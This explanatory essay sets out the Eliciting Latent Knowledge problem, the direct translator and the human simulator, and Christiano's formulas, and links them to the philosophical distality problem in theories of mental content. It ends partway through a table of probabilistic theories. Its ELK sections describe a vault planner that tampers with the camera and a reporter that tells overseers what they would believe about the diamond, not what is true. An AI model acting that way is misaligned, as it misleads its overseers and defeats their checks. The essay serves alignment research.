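# Truth or the labeller's belief: the human simulator, the direct translator and the problem of distal content

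## Background: trained answers and what a state is about

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the AI safety problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. A model that has learned to forecast events may hold information that its users lack. The obvious way to get that information is to train the model on questions that people can answer, then ask it harder ones. But a model trained on people's answers may learn to say either what is true or what a person would believe, and both give the same answers wherever people answer correctly.

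Philosophers of mind have argued about a similar problem since the 1980s. When a frog sees a fly and snaps at it, some state of the frog's brain responds to the fly. The same state also responds to the pattern the fly casts on the frog's retina, and it is surprisingly hard to say why the state should be about the fly rather than the pattern. How much the philosophers' work can help with the engineers' problem depends on how alike the two problems are, and judging that requires some vocabulary from both fields.

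### Training on labelled examples

Supervised training starts with examples that people, called labellers, have labelled, such as a photograph with the word "ripe" or a video clip with the answer "yes". The model is a long calculation that turns an example into an output. Its weights, often many billions of numbers, determine how the calculation goes. At the start, the weights are more or less random, and so are the outputs.

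A loss function measures how far the outputs lie from the labels. Suppose that the output is a number between 0 and 1, where a higher number stands for more confidence in "yes", and that the label is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". One simple loss is the average squared gap between the two:

L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ)²

Here w stands for the weights, xᵢ for the i-th of n examples, f(xᵢ; w) for the model's output on that example, and yᵢ for its label. An output of 0.7 on a "yes" example adds 0.09 to the sum, while an output of 0.9 adds 0.01. The training program works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower L, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times. This procedure is called gradient descent, and most modern AI systems get their abilities from some version of it.

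Language models are trained in a similar loop with other targets. In the first stage, according to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), the loss depends on how the model's guess at the next fragment of text differs from the actual one. Later, people may rate the model's outputs for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and those ratings feed into the signal that adjusts the weights.

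In the formula above, yᵢ is whatever the labeller wrote down. The formula has no term for the fact the labeller was trying to record, so that fact can affect the target only through the labeller. This hardly matters if labellers are careful and the cases are easy, because the label then matches the fact.

Models with the same training loss can behave differently on cases unlike those in their training. Suppose a model is trained to sort photographs of tomatoes into ripe and unripe, and in the training set all the ripe tomatoes, and only those, are red. A model whose output follows redness will have the same loss as one whose output follows ripeness. Their outputs will differ only when they are given other cases, such as a variety that stays green when it is ripe. The labels determine what counts as a good output on the training examples, but what the model does elsewhere also depends on the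 form of the calculation, the starting weights and the details of the training. Developers cannot simply read that behaviour off the loss.

### The SmartVault

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, published *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The paper explains ELK using an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves. The building has a camera, many other sensors, and many actuators, which are devices that can stop a robber when used in the right combination. The owner can watch the room on camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to keep the diamond safe, and so hands the job to an AI system.

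The core of that system is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault might carry out, and forecasts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge whether the outcome in the forecast footage looks good, and another model learns to predict their judgements. A planner then searches through many action sequences for one whose forecast footage should earn a good judgement, and the vault carries it out. This way, nobody has to understand the actions. A plan may involve thousands of coordinated movements that no person could follow, but a person can still look at the resulting video and see a diamond on its pedestal.

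The planner's weakness is that it selects plans whose footage looks good, and keeping the diamond safe is only one way to produce such footage. A plan could also let the diamond be stolen and leave a convincing fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after the thief has left. This does not require malice, because if a search covers enough plans and scores them by their footage, plans that tamper with the camera can score as well as plans that stop the robber.

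One could add more cameras, have them watch one another, and tell the people who judge the footage to pay closer attention. Christiano and colleagues think these precautions are sensible but do not want to rely on them. Extra sensors may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated plan, and ARC wants methods that hold up even in the worst case. They also dislike that the owner would keep buying sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. Someone who cares only about today's systems could reasonably find the first objection weak, since a precaution that works in practice is worth having. The second objection is stronger, because extra sensors make the search for deceptive plans less likely to succeed but do not stop it. It would also help little for one cautious owner to refuse to build such systems if, as ARC fears, they work very well and others build them anyway.

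The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would prefer to ask the model directly, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The predictor forecasts the footage correctly even when the camera has stopped showing the room, and it is hard to see how it could do so unless something in its internal calculation reflected the tampering. If so, the model already contains the missing information. The question is only about the room, so nobody has to settle what the AI is trying to do or whether it is lying. An honest "no" would be enough to reject a plan, even if nobody ever learned how the tampering worked. ARC's later note *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the goal as distinguishing cases where the model predicts that the diamond will actually remain from cases where it predicts that the diamond will merely appear to remain.

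Accurate forecasts may not show that a predictor has inner knowledge. Christiano and colleagues allow that a real model may rely on rough heuristics and correlations, and a heuristic might predict the right camera image without anything inside the model representing the robber. They put "knows" in quotation marks when they first apply it to the predictor. But in the cases that worry them, where the planner's plan works because it tampers with the camera, a forecast that didn't account for the tampering would usually be wrong.

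The predictor outputs video, so ARC adds a reporter, a second model that reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions in human terms. Training the reporter requires labels, which people can supply only for easy cases, because in the hard cases the footage would fool them. For the easy cases, ARC imagines a weak AI at the controls, whose plans people can fully follow and whose attempts at tampering, if any, are obvious. The reporter learns from questions and answers about these scenes, and the owner hopes it will still answer truthfully when the plans become too clever for people to follow. This is the tomato problem with higher stakes, because the labeller's belief about the diamond is true in every training case.

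### Representation, content and misrepresentation

Philosophers ask what thoughts and perceptions are about, and the same question applies to the reporter's "yes". A belief that spring is coming is about the coming of spring. The needle of a fuel gauge is, in a weaker sense, about the level in the tank. Philosophers call such states representations, and they call what a representation is about its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates the question of what makes a state a representation from the question of what gives it its particular content. Someone can be quite sure that a state represents something without knowing what it represents.

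The content of a representation determines when it is correct. A belief that today is sunny is true on a cold, sunny day, but the same inner state would be false if it were a belief that today is hot. Whether a belief is true therefore depends on its content as well as the weather, so we cannot say that a state is mistaken without knowing what it is about.

A state misrepresents when its content does not fit the facts on some occasion. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of glimpsing crumpled paper blowing down a street and taking it for a cat. Your state is in error because its content, "cat", does not match its target, the paper it is aimed at on this occasion. Many philosophers think that the possibility of such error is essential to representation. If a state counted as correct no matter what caused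 it, it would be odd to say that it represented anything.

Frogs have become the standard example in this literature, largely because of an experiment that Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues reported in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959). A frog surrounded by motionless food will starve, but it will leap at anything the size of an insect or a worm if it moves like one, and a small dangling object fools it easily. To find out what signals the eye sends to the brain, they recorded from single fibres in the optic nerve while the frog faced the inside of a 14-inch metal hemisphere, on which they moved small objects with magnets.

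They found four groups of fibres, each responsive to a different feature of the image. One group responded to small dark objects with a curved outline and hardly at all to straight edges or changes in general lighting. In one test they used a large colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view. A fibre of this group stayed silent when they waved the photograph in front of the eye, but fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across it. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together, the fibre fell silent again.

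In a pond, such a signal often indicates food. In the laboratory, an experimenter's black disk triggers it just as well, and if the frog were free it would probably snap at the disk. Whether the frog has made a mistake depends on the content of the state in its brain. The frog is mistaken if the content is "fly", but not if it is "small, dark, moving thing", because the disk is one. The frog's behaviour and wiring are the same on either account.

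### Distal and proximal

Both of those candidate contents place the object of the frog's state out in the world. There are others closer to home. The philosopher Justin Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, traces the steps in the common toad, which has a cluster of midbrain cells, the T5(2) cells, that become active when a worm crawls by. The worm reflects light. A stream of photons reaches the eye and leaves a worm-shaped impression on the retina. The impression sets off a pattern of activity in the optic nerve, and this in turn activates the T5(2) cells:

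worm → light → retinal impression → optic nerve activity → T5(2) activity

An item on such a chain is more distal the farther it is from the representing state, and more proximal the nearer it is. The worm is distal and the retinal impression is proximal. The terms are relative, so the light is proximal compared with the worm but distal compared with the optic nerve.

Most people would readily say that the toad's state is about the worm, and that their own perceptual states are also about objects in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that when you see a chair across a room, you represent a solid object at some distance from you, not the light coming from it or the firing in your retinas. Otherwise you would not try to walk over and sit down. It is hard to say what makes the toad's state about the worm, because everything the state registers about the worm comes through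 the retina. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes the same kind of chain, from a dog through reflected light and a projection on the retina to a neural activation, as background to the question of what the inner states of machine-learning systems represent.

The choice between distal and proximal content again decides what counts as a mistake. If the toad's state is about worms, the toad is mistaken when a strip of card that looks and moves like a worm triggers that state. If the state is about worm-shaped patterns on the retina, the card causes no mistake, because the pattern is there. The toad is then mistaken only when injury or stray nerve activity sets off the cells without the pattern.

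The same choice arises for the reporter in the vault. Suppose it answers, "Yes, the diamond is there." On one reading, the answer is correct if and only if the diamond is on the pedestal. On the other, it is correct if and only if a person who saw the footage would believe that the diamond is on the pedestal. The Alignment Research Center calls a reporter that answers in the first way a direct translator and one that answers in the second way a human simulator. A table in its *ELK prize results* shows the two giving the same answer in one case and opposite answers in another. If a thief has left a good fake, "yes" is a misrepresentation on the first reading but correct on the second, because a person would believe the diamond is there, even though the owner meant to ask about the diamond itself. The labels from the easy cases fit both readings, so they don't settle whether the trained "yes"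 is about the diamond or about what a person would believe.

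## The direct translator and the human simulator

We can't describe how a direct translator and a human simulator would each arrive at their answers without some account of how the predictor works inside, and nobody can yet give one for a model as capable as the vault's predictor. Christiano and colleagues therefore choose a simple design, suppose that the predictor and the labeller both reason that way, and ask what a reporter might learn.

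### The test case

The design is a Bayes net, which consists of a diagram and some probabilities. Each node in the diagram is a variable that stands for a feature of the situation, and arrows run into it from the nodes it depends on. A small net for the vault might have three nodes: whether the diamond is on the pedestal, whether someone has frozen the camera's picture, and whether the footage shows a diamond. Arrows run from the first two nodes to the third, and a table gives the chance that the footage shows a diamond for each combination of the first two. If someone froze the picture while the diamond was still there, that chance is close to 1 wherever the diamond is now.

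Together, the tables determine the probability of every combination of values. Following the arrows from causes to footage is easy. But working back from the footage to its probable causes, which statisticians call inference, can be very hard in a large net, because many combinations of causes might explain the same footage.

The predictor's net has nodes for the opening footage, the vault's actions and the footage that follows. Many other nodes lie in between, and these may represent anything from the presence of the diamond to the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the opening footage and the actions at their known values, computes joint probabilities for all the other nodes, and outputs the probabilities for the later footage. Any tampering that the forecast accounts for is represented somewhere in those joint probabilities.

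The labeller has her own net, with different nodes. She sees all the footage and the list of actions, infers the values of her other nodes, and answers using the nodes relevant to the question.

No real predictor is likely to be this tidy. Christiano and colleagues reply that a predictor could work this way, at least in part, and that a training method meant for the worst case should not fail if it does. They also report that the other simple designs they considered had similar problems. The argument shows that a training method can fail, but not how often it would.

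### Two ways to fill in the human net

Both reporters fill in the labeller's nodes and then answer from those nodes as she would. They get the values from different places.

The direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into the labeller's terms. Suppose the labeller has one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has a node for every point in space, which records what is there. The translator searches these nodes for the diamond, then sets the labeller's node to the value that covers that point. If the diamond is in a robber's pack, the labeller's node gets that value, whatever the footage shows.

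The human simulator takes from the predictor only the opening footage, the actions and the predicted later footage. It puts these into a copy of the labeller's net and runs her inference on them. It doesn't use anything else the predictor has worked out, including any tampering. Christiano and colleagues describe the translator as filling in what the labeller should believe, and the simulator as filling in what she would believe if she saw the footage and the actions.

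The Alignment Research Center gives an example in which the translator and the simulator suddenly start to give different answers. A robber puts up a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the room with the diamond in it. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and half as long on each attempt after that. A viewer can see it move on the first nine attempts, but on the tenth it goes up between two frames. The translator's answers hardly change between attempts nine and ten, because the thefts are almost identical. The simulator reports the first nine thefts but answers that the diamond is safe on the tenth.

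A simulator need not intend to deceive anyone. It runs the labeller's inference and outputs the result, using the same calculation whether the result is true or false. Christiano made a similar point in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, where he called the honest policy "intended" and its rival "instrumental". The instrumental policy gives whatever answers earn a low loss, which means predicting the labeller when the loss measures agreement with the labeller. He relates this to deceptive alignment, the worry that a model might behave well in training to serve a later aim, but thinks his own idea makes sense without defining alignment or an optimiser. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses the newer names, "direct translator" and "human simulator", to describe what language models might do.

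### The formulas

Before the ELK paper, Christiano had written the two policies as formulas. They start from a person's model of the world, which has four parts:

- S is the set of possible histories of the world, described in the person's own terms, and s is one such history.
- P gives the probability of each history before the person has observed anything.
- Ω is the set of possible observations, such as all possible videos, and ω is one of them.
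- O gives the observation that each history would produce, so O(s) is what the person would see if s were the actual history.

The AI has its own histories S′, probabilities P′ and observation function O′, but it shares Ω with the person. The expression P(s | O(s) = ω) stands for the person's probabilities after she has seen ω. She gets them by discarding every history that would not have produced ω and rescaling the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1.

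Two more functions complete the set. Answer takes a question q and a set of probabilities over the person's histories, and returns an answer in ordinary language. The function c translates a history in the AI's terms into one in the person's terms. The two policies are then:

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

IntendedAnswer is the direct translator, which infers with the AI's model, translates the result with c, and then answers. HumanAnswer is the human simulator, which infers with the person's model and then answers. HumanAnswer idealises the person somewhat, since it assumes she makes no mistakes in her inference.

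Some invented numbers show how the two can disagree about the same ω. Let ω be footage in which the diamond never leaves its pedestal, along with a list of actions that contains an odd run of commands. The labeller starts with a 10% chance of theft. In her model, such an ω always results if there is no theft and results from one theft in a hundred, and the commands mean nothing to her. After seeing ω, she has

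P(no theft | ω) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.999

and HumanAnswer is "yes, it is there". The AI's model includes the fact that those commands freeze the camera's picture, and after the same ω it puts 95% on histories in which a thief has the diamond. The function c translates these into human histories in which a thief has the diamond, so IntendedAnswer is "no".

Here the AI has the same data as the human but infers more from it because it has a better model. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a more everyday example in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A drone streams its laser-ranging data to a person, who receives every point but can't interpret the data. The drone's AI uses it to judge the shapes and distances of objects.

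HumanAnswer does without c, but it still connects the AI's histories with the person's by an indirect route:

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

To compute the indirect map c*, we start with a history s′ in the AI's terms, work out the observation it would produce, and ask what the person would infer from that observation. The result is a probability distribution over histories in her terms, whereas c gives a single history. If the diamond is safe in one history and a thief has left a perfect illusion in another, c maps them to different histories. But both produce the same footage, so c* must give the same distribution for both, with most of the probability on the diamond being safe, and it loses the difference that the owner asked about.

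The direct map c also loses information. If the AI's histories contain bacteria and the person has never heard of them, c leaves the bacteria out, and the translated history includes only Alice falling ill. That seems acceptable, because nobody with the person's concepts could have asked about the bacteria.

It is harder to say what makes c the right translation. Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot say precisely what the translating functions should do, or even why such functions should exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's net and the human net both forecast well because each corresponds to reality in some way, so a translation should go from the predictor's net to reality and then to the human net. The definition of a direct translator therefore depends on a relation between a model and the world that they do not explain.

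They can still work without a general account, because in some cases the right translation is obvious. One of their examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives a step if two or three of its neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes alive if three are, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The predictor models individual cells. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they explain changes in these numbers using objects, such as a "D", which has size 5 and moves diagonally.

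In fact a D is a precise pattern of cells. To find the probability of a D at some place and time, the translator adds up the predictor's probabilities for all the cell histories with that pattern there. For each cell history, the simulator instead works out what counts people would see and how likely they would then think it is that a D is there. It averages these figures, weighting each by the predictor's probability for that history. If some other arrangement of cells produced the same counts, the simulator would report a D just as confidently.

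### A thousand scenes

In another example with invented numbers, a reporter trains on 1,000 scenes from the vault, each paired with the question of whether the diamond is on the pedestal. The labeller understands every scene and answers correctly. If they output 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", a direct translator and a human simulator both match all 1,000 labels and have zero loss.

Suppose instead that she gets 20 scenes wrong because, at a certain angle, she mistakes a reflection for the diamond. The simulator reproduces her mistake and still matches all 1,000 labels. The translator gives the true answer for those 20 scenes, and the training program marks it wrong each time. Its loss is 20/1,000, or 0.02, so training now favours the simulator.

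After training, the owner tests the reporter on 100 new scenes, 10 of which contain thefts that no viewer could detect. The simulator wrongly answers "yes" in those 10. The translator is right in all 100, provided the predictor has correctly inferred what happened.

| Scenes | Translator: matches labeller | Simulator: matches labeller | Translator: matches facts | Simulator: matches facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
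| 1,000 in training, no mistakes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 in training, 20 mistakes | 980 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 980 |
| 100 later, 10 undetectable thefts | 90 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

If the owner checked the reporter by asking the labeller about the 100 later scenes, the simulator would seem to make no errors and the translator would seem to make 10. Undetectable thefts could also rise above 10 in 100, because the vault's planner would now be searching for plans that get a good answer from the simulator.

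A direct translator can report only what the predictor has worked out. Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthful answers, which match the facts, from honest ones, which match the answerer's own best guess. In their example, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they mislead him, his call is honest but untrue. A direct translator is honest in this sense, but its answers can be untrue when the predictor is wrong about the world.

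### Mistakes in the labels

The 20 mistakes favour the simulator because they follow from what the labeller saw. If she had instead entered the wrong label by accident on 20 random scenes, a simulator would have reported what she believed, and the training program would have marked it wrong along with the direct translator.

Friedl and colleagues formalize this as a theorem. They model training with causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for a decision and its reward. They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every "robustly capable" agent will answer as the evaluator would. A robustly capable agent chooses the best policy under every possible change of circumstances. No real model does that, so the theorem describes a limiting case, but training should also push less capable models toward the evaluator's answers to the extent that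 they can learn the pattern in the mistakes.

Labels can also be arbitrary without being false. A commenter on *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* observed that many strings of text may answer a question correctly, and that a model has to pick the one the labeller would use. To do that, it needs a fairly good grasp of how people think, which is most of what a simulator needs.

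As one remedy, Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when a person finds it clearly worse than an alternative, so that a true answer is not marked down for unexpected wording. They would also train an AI critic to point out how the labeller might be wrong, so that she could withhold judgement in doubtful cases. Developers could then recheck or discard the few examples that most influence the reporter. In a comment on *a problem and three ideas*, Christiano describes a method in which a simple and a more complex labelling process judge the same cases, and only the cases on which they agree are kept. He thinks the agreement has to be exact, because otherwise the instrumental policy will do better.

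Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, treats labelling mistakes as more central. He argues that the best possible model of how cases relate to labels will always include the person who supplied the labels. Christiano and colleagues discuss this argument but set the issue aside for two reasons. Naive training might produce a simulator even with perfect labels, so the method has to change in any case. And a method that favoured the translator on perfect labels would still favour it if a few labels were wrong. In the example above, a built-in preference for the translator worth more than 0.02 of loss would outweigh all 20 mistakes.

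The tolerable rate of labelling errors depends on the amount of training data. By their estimate, a reporter that could learn from 10,000 examples would cope with any error rate well below one in 10,000. If it needed a billion examples, the rate might have to be below one in a billion, which they think careful people could perhaps achieve when very confident of their answers. It makes sense to begin with the problem that remains when the labels are perfect, but the argument gives little reason for confidence in ordinary datasets, whose labellers surely make predictable mistakes far more often than that.

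### Perfect labels

Perfect labels remove the simulator's advantage, so the simulator and the translator fit them equally well. Training could then favour one only if the two differed in some other way, such as how complicated each is or how much of the predictor's existing computation it can use.

Friedl and colleagues also prove that if the evaluator never errs in training but would err in some other circumstances, a training method that is indifferent between agents equally capable in training may produce one that simulates the evaluator. In their example, a model learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels, all of them correct. The model later faces code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find, and training has not determined whether it will report the faults or give the verdict the engineer would give. The proof assumes that the developers and the AI describe the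 world with the same variables, so the difficulty can arise even when there is no need to translate between different models of the world.

The theorem shows that a simulator may result, but gives no probability. It also depends heavily on the assumption that training is "indifferent" between solutions with the same loss. Gradient descent does favour some of these solutions over others, though nobody knows in general whether it would favour the translator here. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an account for lay readers, compares the outcome to a coin flip, but there is no reason to think the odds are even.

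In *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano reports that many of the optimists he has met among machine-learning researchers expect smart enough models to generalise honestly. They reason that a model which already understands a situation only has to put that understanding into words. He worries that predicting a person's answer may come just as naturally, particularly to a model that already has to predict people for its main task. It could reuse that machinery, whereas translation might need new machinery. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is based on a measurement of how much work each reporter would take. Christiano and colleagues go on to look for richer training data, and for penalties on features such as complexity, that might favour the translator.

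### Only unambiguous questions

The simulator's wrong answers would be less worrying if they came from vague questions, so Christiano and colleagues count a failure only when the model, in some recognisable sense, knows better and the answer is plainly wrong. The question must concern something concrete that people already understand, and the case must be a central one. For example, a thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and takes the original has clearly stolen it. If someone replaced the diamond's atoms with new carbon atoms over many years, people could argue about whether it was still the same diamond, so ARC does not require any particular answer.

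A question does not become ambiguous just because an AI describes the world in an unfamiliar way. Suppose an AI represents a room as constantly changing physical fields, with no lasting objects, and a person asks whether this is the chair she sat on a minute ago. Christiano and colleagues think the AI should answer "yes" if nobody has touched the chair. If someone has secretly swapped it for an identical one, the AI would be plainly wrong to answer that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

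They call this restricted problem "narrow" ELK and argue that it may be enough for safety. If things are going well, people should be able to tell whether they are alive and healthy without settling borderline cases, and they can leave harder questions to their later, wiser selves. This is more a hope than a result, and they admit that asking whether people are alive and healthy would not reveal subtle manipulation of people's views, which would need some other defence.

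One reader of *a problem and three ideas* doubted that even simple questions have a "real" answer for the intended policy to give. If the person asking is worried about a security breach, "No one entered the data center" might be a reasonable reply even though an authorised employee has gone in. Christiano replied that nobody has a precise general definition of answering honestly, but that everyone can see how it differs from imitating a person, since people can be mistaken or manipulated. In his example, an intruder enters the data centre, takes control of the drives that hold the surveillance logs and removes every trace of the visit. A simulator would answer that no one had entered, which is false on any reasonable reading of "no one".

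## The distality problem in theories of content

The direct translator depends on a relation between a model and the world that Christiano and colleagues do not explain. Philosophers have long looked for such a relation between brains and the world. They want to say what makes the activity of a few cells in a toad's midbrain about a worm, without using words like "means" or "refers to", since those are the words they hope to explain. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, treats it as a basic fact that perception has distal content. The simplest theories of content, and some sophisticated ones, do not imply that it does.

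### The crude causal theory

A photograph of one of two identical twins, Judy and Trudy, looks equally like both, but it is a photograph of Judy if Judy was in front of the camera. This example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* takes from the philosopher Dennis Stampe, helps show why many philosophers explain what a representation is about by its causes and not by resemblance.

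On the simplest theory of this kind, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the "crude causal theory", a type of state means whatever reliably causes it. Worms reliably cause activity in the toad's T5(2) cells, so the activity means that there is a worm. Nobody accepts the theory in this form, as Garson remarks, but its difficulties also arise in theories that people do accept.

A worm causes T5(2) activity by leaving a worm-shaped impression on the retina, and that impression also reliably causes the activity. If the activity means whatever reliably causes it, then it also means that there is a worm-shaped impression on the retina. The rule gives no reason to prefer one of these contents to the other, or to prefer either to a pattern of light or of activity in the optic nerve. Requiring greater reliability makes the problem worse, because it favours the impression over the worm. A worm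 in deep shade may leave no usable impression, and so fail to cause the activity.

Hearing raises the same difficulty. When a dog barks, the causes of the listener's state include the dog, the sound, the vibration of the eardrum and the movement of a small bone in the ear.

The distality problem remains even if we count only the causes that operate in normal conditions, when the light is good, the view is clear and the brain is healthy. This restriction excludes many unwanted causes of a "dog" state, such as LSD, electrodes in the brain and foxes seen through fog. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, retinal images of dogs cause the state in normal conditions too. Good light makes the causal chain from dog to image to belief more reliable, but the image is still part of it.

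### Three kinds of indeterminacy

A theory leaves content indeterminate when it allows several contents for a state that seems to have only one. The distality problem is one way this can happen. Two other problems look similar, but solving either may not solve the distality problem.

The disjunction problem is about how a state can be wrong. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a strict form of the crude theory, on which a state means "cat" only if cats always cause it. A fox caused Joan's state, so the state cannot mean "cat". It must mean something like "cat or small fox", so Joan has made no mistake. On this theory, whatever causes a state becomes part of its content, so the state can never be wrong.

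The cat and the fox are competing candidates for content at the same point in the causal chain, whereas the worm and the retinal impression are at different points. Roche and Sober describe this difference in terms of time in *Disjunction and Distality*. "Dog" and "dog or fox" concern the same moment, but the dog comes before the retinal image it causes.

Philosophers also disagree about which property of the worm the toad represents. They call this the vertical problem, and they call the distality problem the horizontal one. Karen Neander held that T5(2) activity represents a small, elongated thing moving parallel to its longest axis. Others prefer "food" or "worm". All of them agree that the state is about the thing on the ground in front of the toad.

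Experiments can help with the vertical problem, and Balthazar describes the relevant comparisons in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*. A small, elongated piece of cardboard that moves in the right way activates the cells, although it is not food. Food that lacks those features does not activate them. The cells therefore respond to shape and movement, not to food value. But these tests do not separate the moving object from its image on the retina, because the cardboard also produces a worm-shaped image.

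Another example is the dragonfly, which has neurons that stay silent until a target of the right size moves in the right direction. Their activity sends the dragonfly on a course that catches the prey about 95% of the time. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga uses this case to separate the horizontal question (mosquito or pattern of light?) from the vertical one (mosquito, black thing or nutritious thing?), and warns that they may need different solutions. He thinks that ruling out odd disjunctive properties, such as "mosquito or flying pig", is a general problem in philosophy that a theory of content can't fairly be expected to solve. That seems fair for flying pigs, which dragonflies never meet, but it is less convincing for Joan's fox, which did cause her belief.

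Artiga objects to the proposal that the state has all of these contents at once, because a theory should also assign contents that roughly fit common sense and science. He repeats Neander's joke that a theory on which every mental state means "today is Tuesday" would leave nothing indeterminate but would still be terrible. Multiple contents would also make it hard to say when a state is mistaken, because when the toad sees the piece of cardboard, its state would be correct about its retina but wrong about there being a worm.

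### Why natural selection does not settle it

Many philosophers have tried to improve on the crude theory by appealing to functions. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function, because only the pumping helped earlier animals survive and so explains why hearts exist. Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which content depends on functions of this sort. In Neander's version, a state is about worms if some mechanism has the function of producing that state in response to worms.

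This allows for error, because a mechanism can fail to perform its function. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping. Likewise, a stray signal in the optic nerve may set off the toad's cells when nothing is there, and that is a mistake even if it happens often.

We cannot tell from the history of selection whether the state of a toad's worm detector is about the worm or the retinal impression. Natural selection favoured toads whose cells responded to worms, since those toads caught more food. But the cells could respond to worms only by responding to worm-shaped impressions, so selection favoured the detector for responding to the impressions as well, and the detector has both functions. According to Balthazar, Neander accepted this step: if selection favours a system for doing one thing by doing another, it favours the system for doing both.

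The distinction between functions and side effects rules out neither candidate, because the response to the retinal impression is not a side effect like the thump of the heart. The older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories explains that the thump does not count as a function because it contributed nothing to survival. The response to the impression did contribute, because it was a step towards catching the worm.

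Knowing more about the toad's evolution wouldn't help either. In a natural setting, any mutation that improved the response to worms through the eye would also improve the response to the impressions that worms make on the retina. Artiga cites a mathematical demonstration by Manolo Martínez that representing any of the features along the causal chain gives the same fitness. The same holds for learning, as long as the learner gets its information about worms through the retina.

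An obvious reply is that toads eat worms, not retinal impressions. The philosopher Ruth Millikan develops this reply by considering what the systems that use the state need in order to succeed. Neander adds a rule that favours the worm because the detector responded to the impression only as a means of responding to the worm. Both proposals add to the claim that content is what selection favoured a detector for responding to, which alone does not decide between the worm and the impression.

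### Content from probabilities

Other philosophers have tried to explain content using statistics instead of functions. Chris Eliasmith, for example, proposed that a neural state represents whichever of its causes has the highest statistical dependence with it. This approach resembles a common method in neuroscience, in which researchers present many stimuli, find the one that makes a neuron respond most strongly, and take the neuron to represent it.

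Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that informational theories of content give contents that are too proximal. They consider the fusiform face area, a brain region that most researchers think represents faces. Suppose a network there becomes active when a face is present. Whenever someone sees a face, structures in the thalamus, which lie earlier in the visual pathway, are active too. The activity in the face area will normally depend more closely on those structures than on the face, so these theories imply that the face area represents the thalamus.

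This is plausible, but Artiga and Sebastián do not prove that the dependence on the nearer cause must be higher. Roche and Sober prove it for a simple kind of causal chain and a large number of theories.

### Roche and Sober's two tests

A purely probabilistic causal theory determines what a belief state means using only a list of the state's possible causes and the probabilities that connect them with it. These probabilities must be objective, such as how often the state occurs when a dog is present. If they were degrees of belief, the theory would be using beliefs to explain the content of beliefs.

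Let b be a type of perceptual belief, and let B be the proposition that some organism has a belief of that type at a given time. The causes of b form a chain:

Cd → X → Cp → B

X is the content the theory ought to give, such as "that is a dog". Cp is a more proximal cause, such as a dog-shaped pattern on the retina. Cd is a more distal cause, such as someone opening a gate and letting the dog in.

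Roche and Sober make two assumptions about the chain. First, each cause raises the probability of everything that comes after it. Second, each link screens off the earlier links from the later ones. For example, once we know whether the pattern is on the retina, finding out whether there is a dog makes no further difference to the probability of the belief:

Pr(B | Cp & X) = Pr(B | Cp)

Pr(B | not-Cp & X) = Pr(B | not-Cp)

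A theory passes the distality test if, for at least one set of probabilities consistent with these assumptions, it gives X as the content rather than Cp or Cd.

In the disjunction test, the candidate contents are X, Y and "X or Y", where X and Y never occur together and b sometimes occurs with each. For example, X might be a dog and Y a fox at a distance. A theory passes if, for at least one set of probabilities, it gives X as the content rather than Y or "X or Y".

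Both tests are lenient because the probabilities need not match those of any real animal. A theory could pass and still give the wrong content in every case that has ever occurred. Roche and Sober therefore call passing "a minor victory" but treat failure as enough to reject a theory.

### Eight theories and 240 hybrids

The basic theories come in four types, each with two versions. One version uses the probability of the cause given the belief, and the other uses the probability of the belief given the cause. Maximum-probability theories require this probability to be 1. Increase-in-probability theories require only that the belief make the cause more likely, or the cause make the belief more likely. Highest-probability theories select the candidate cause for which this probability is highest. Highest-degree-of-confirmation theories select the candidate for which the probability rises most.

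| Theory | b means X if and only if | Passes distality test | Passes disjunction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Pr(X given B) = 1 | No | No |
| T2 | Pr(B given X) = 1 | No | Yes |
| T3 | Pr(X given B) is higher than Pr(X) | No | Yes |
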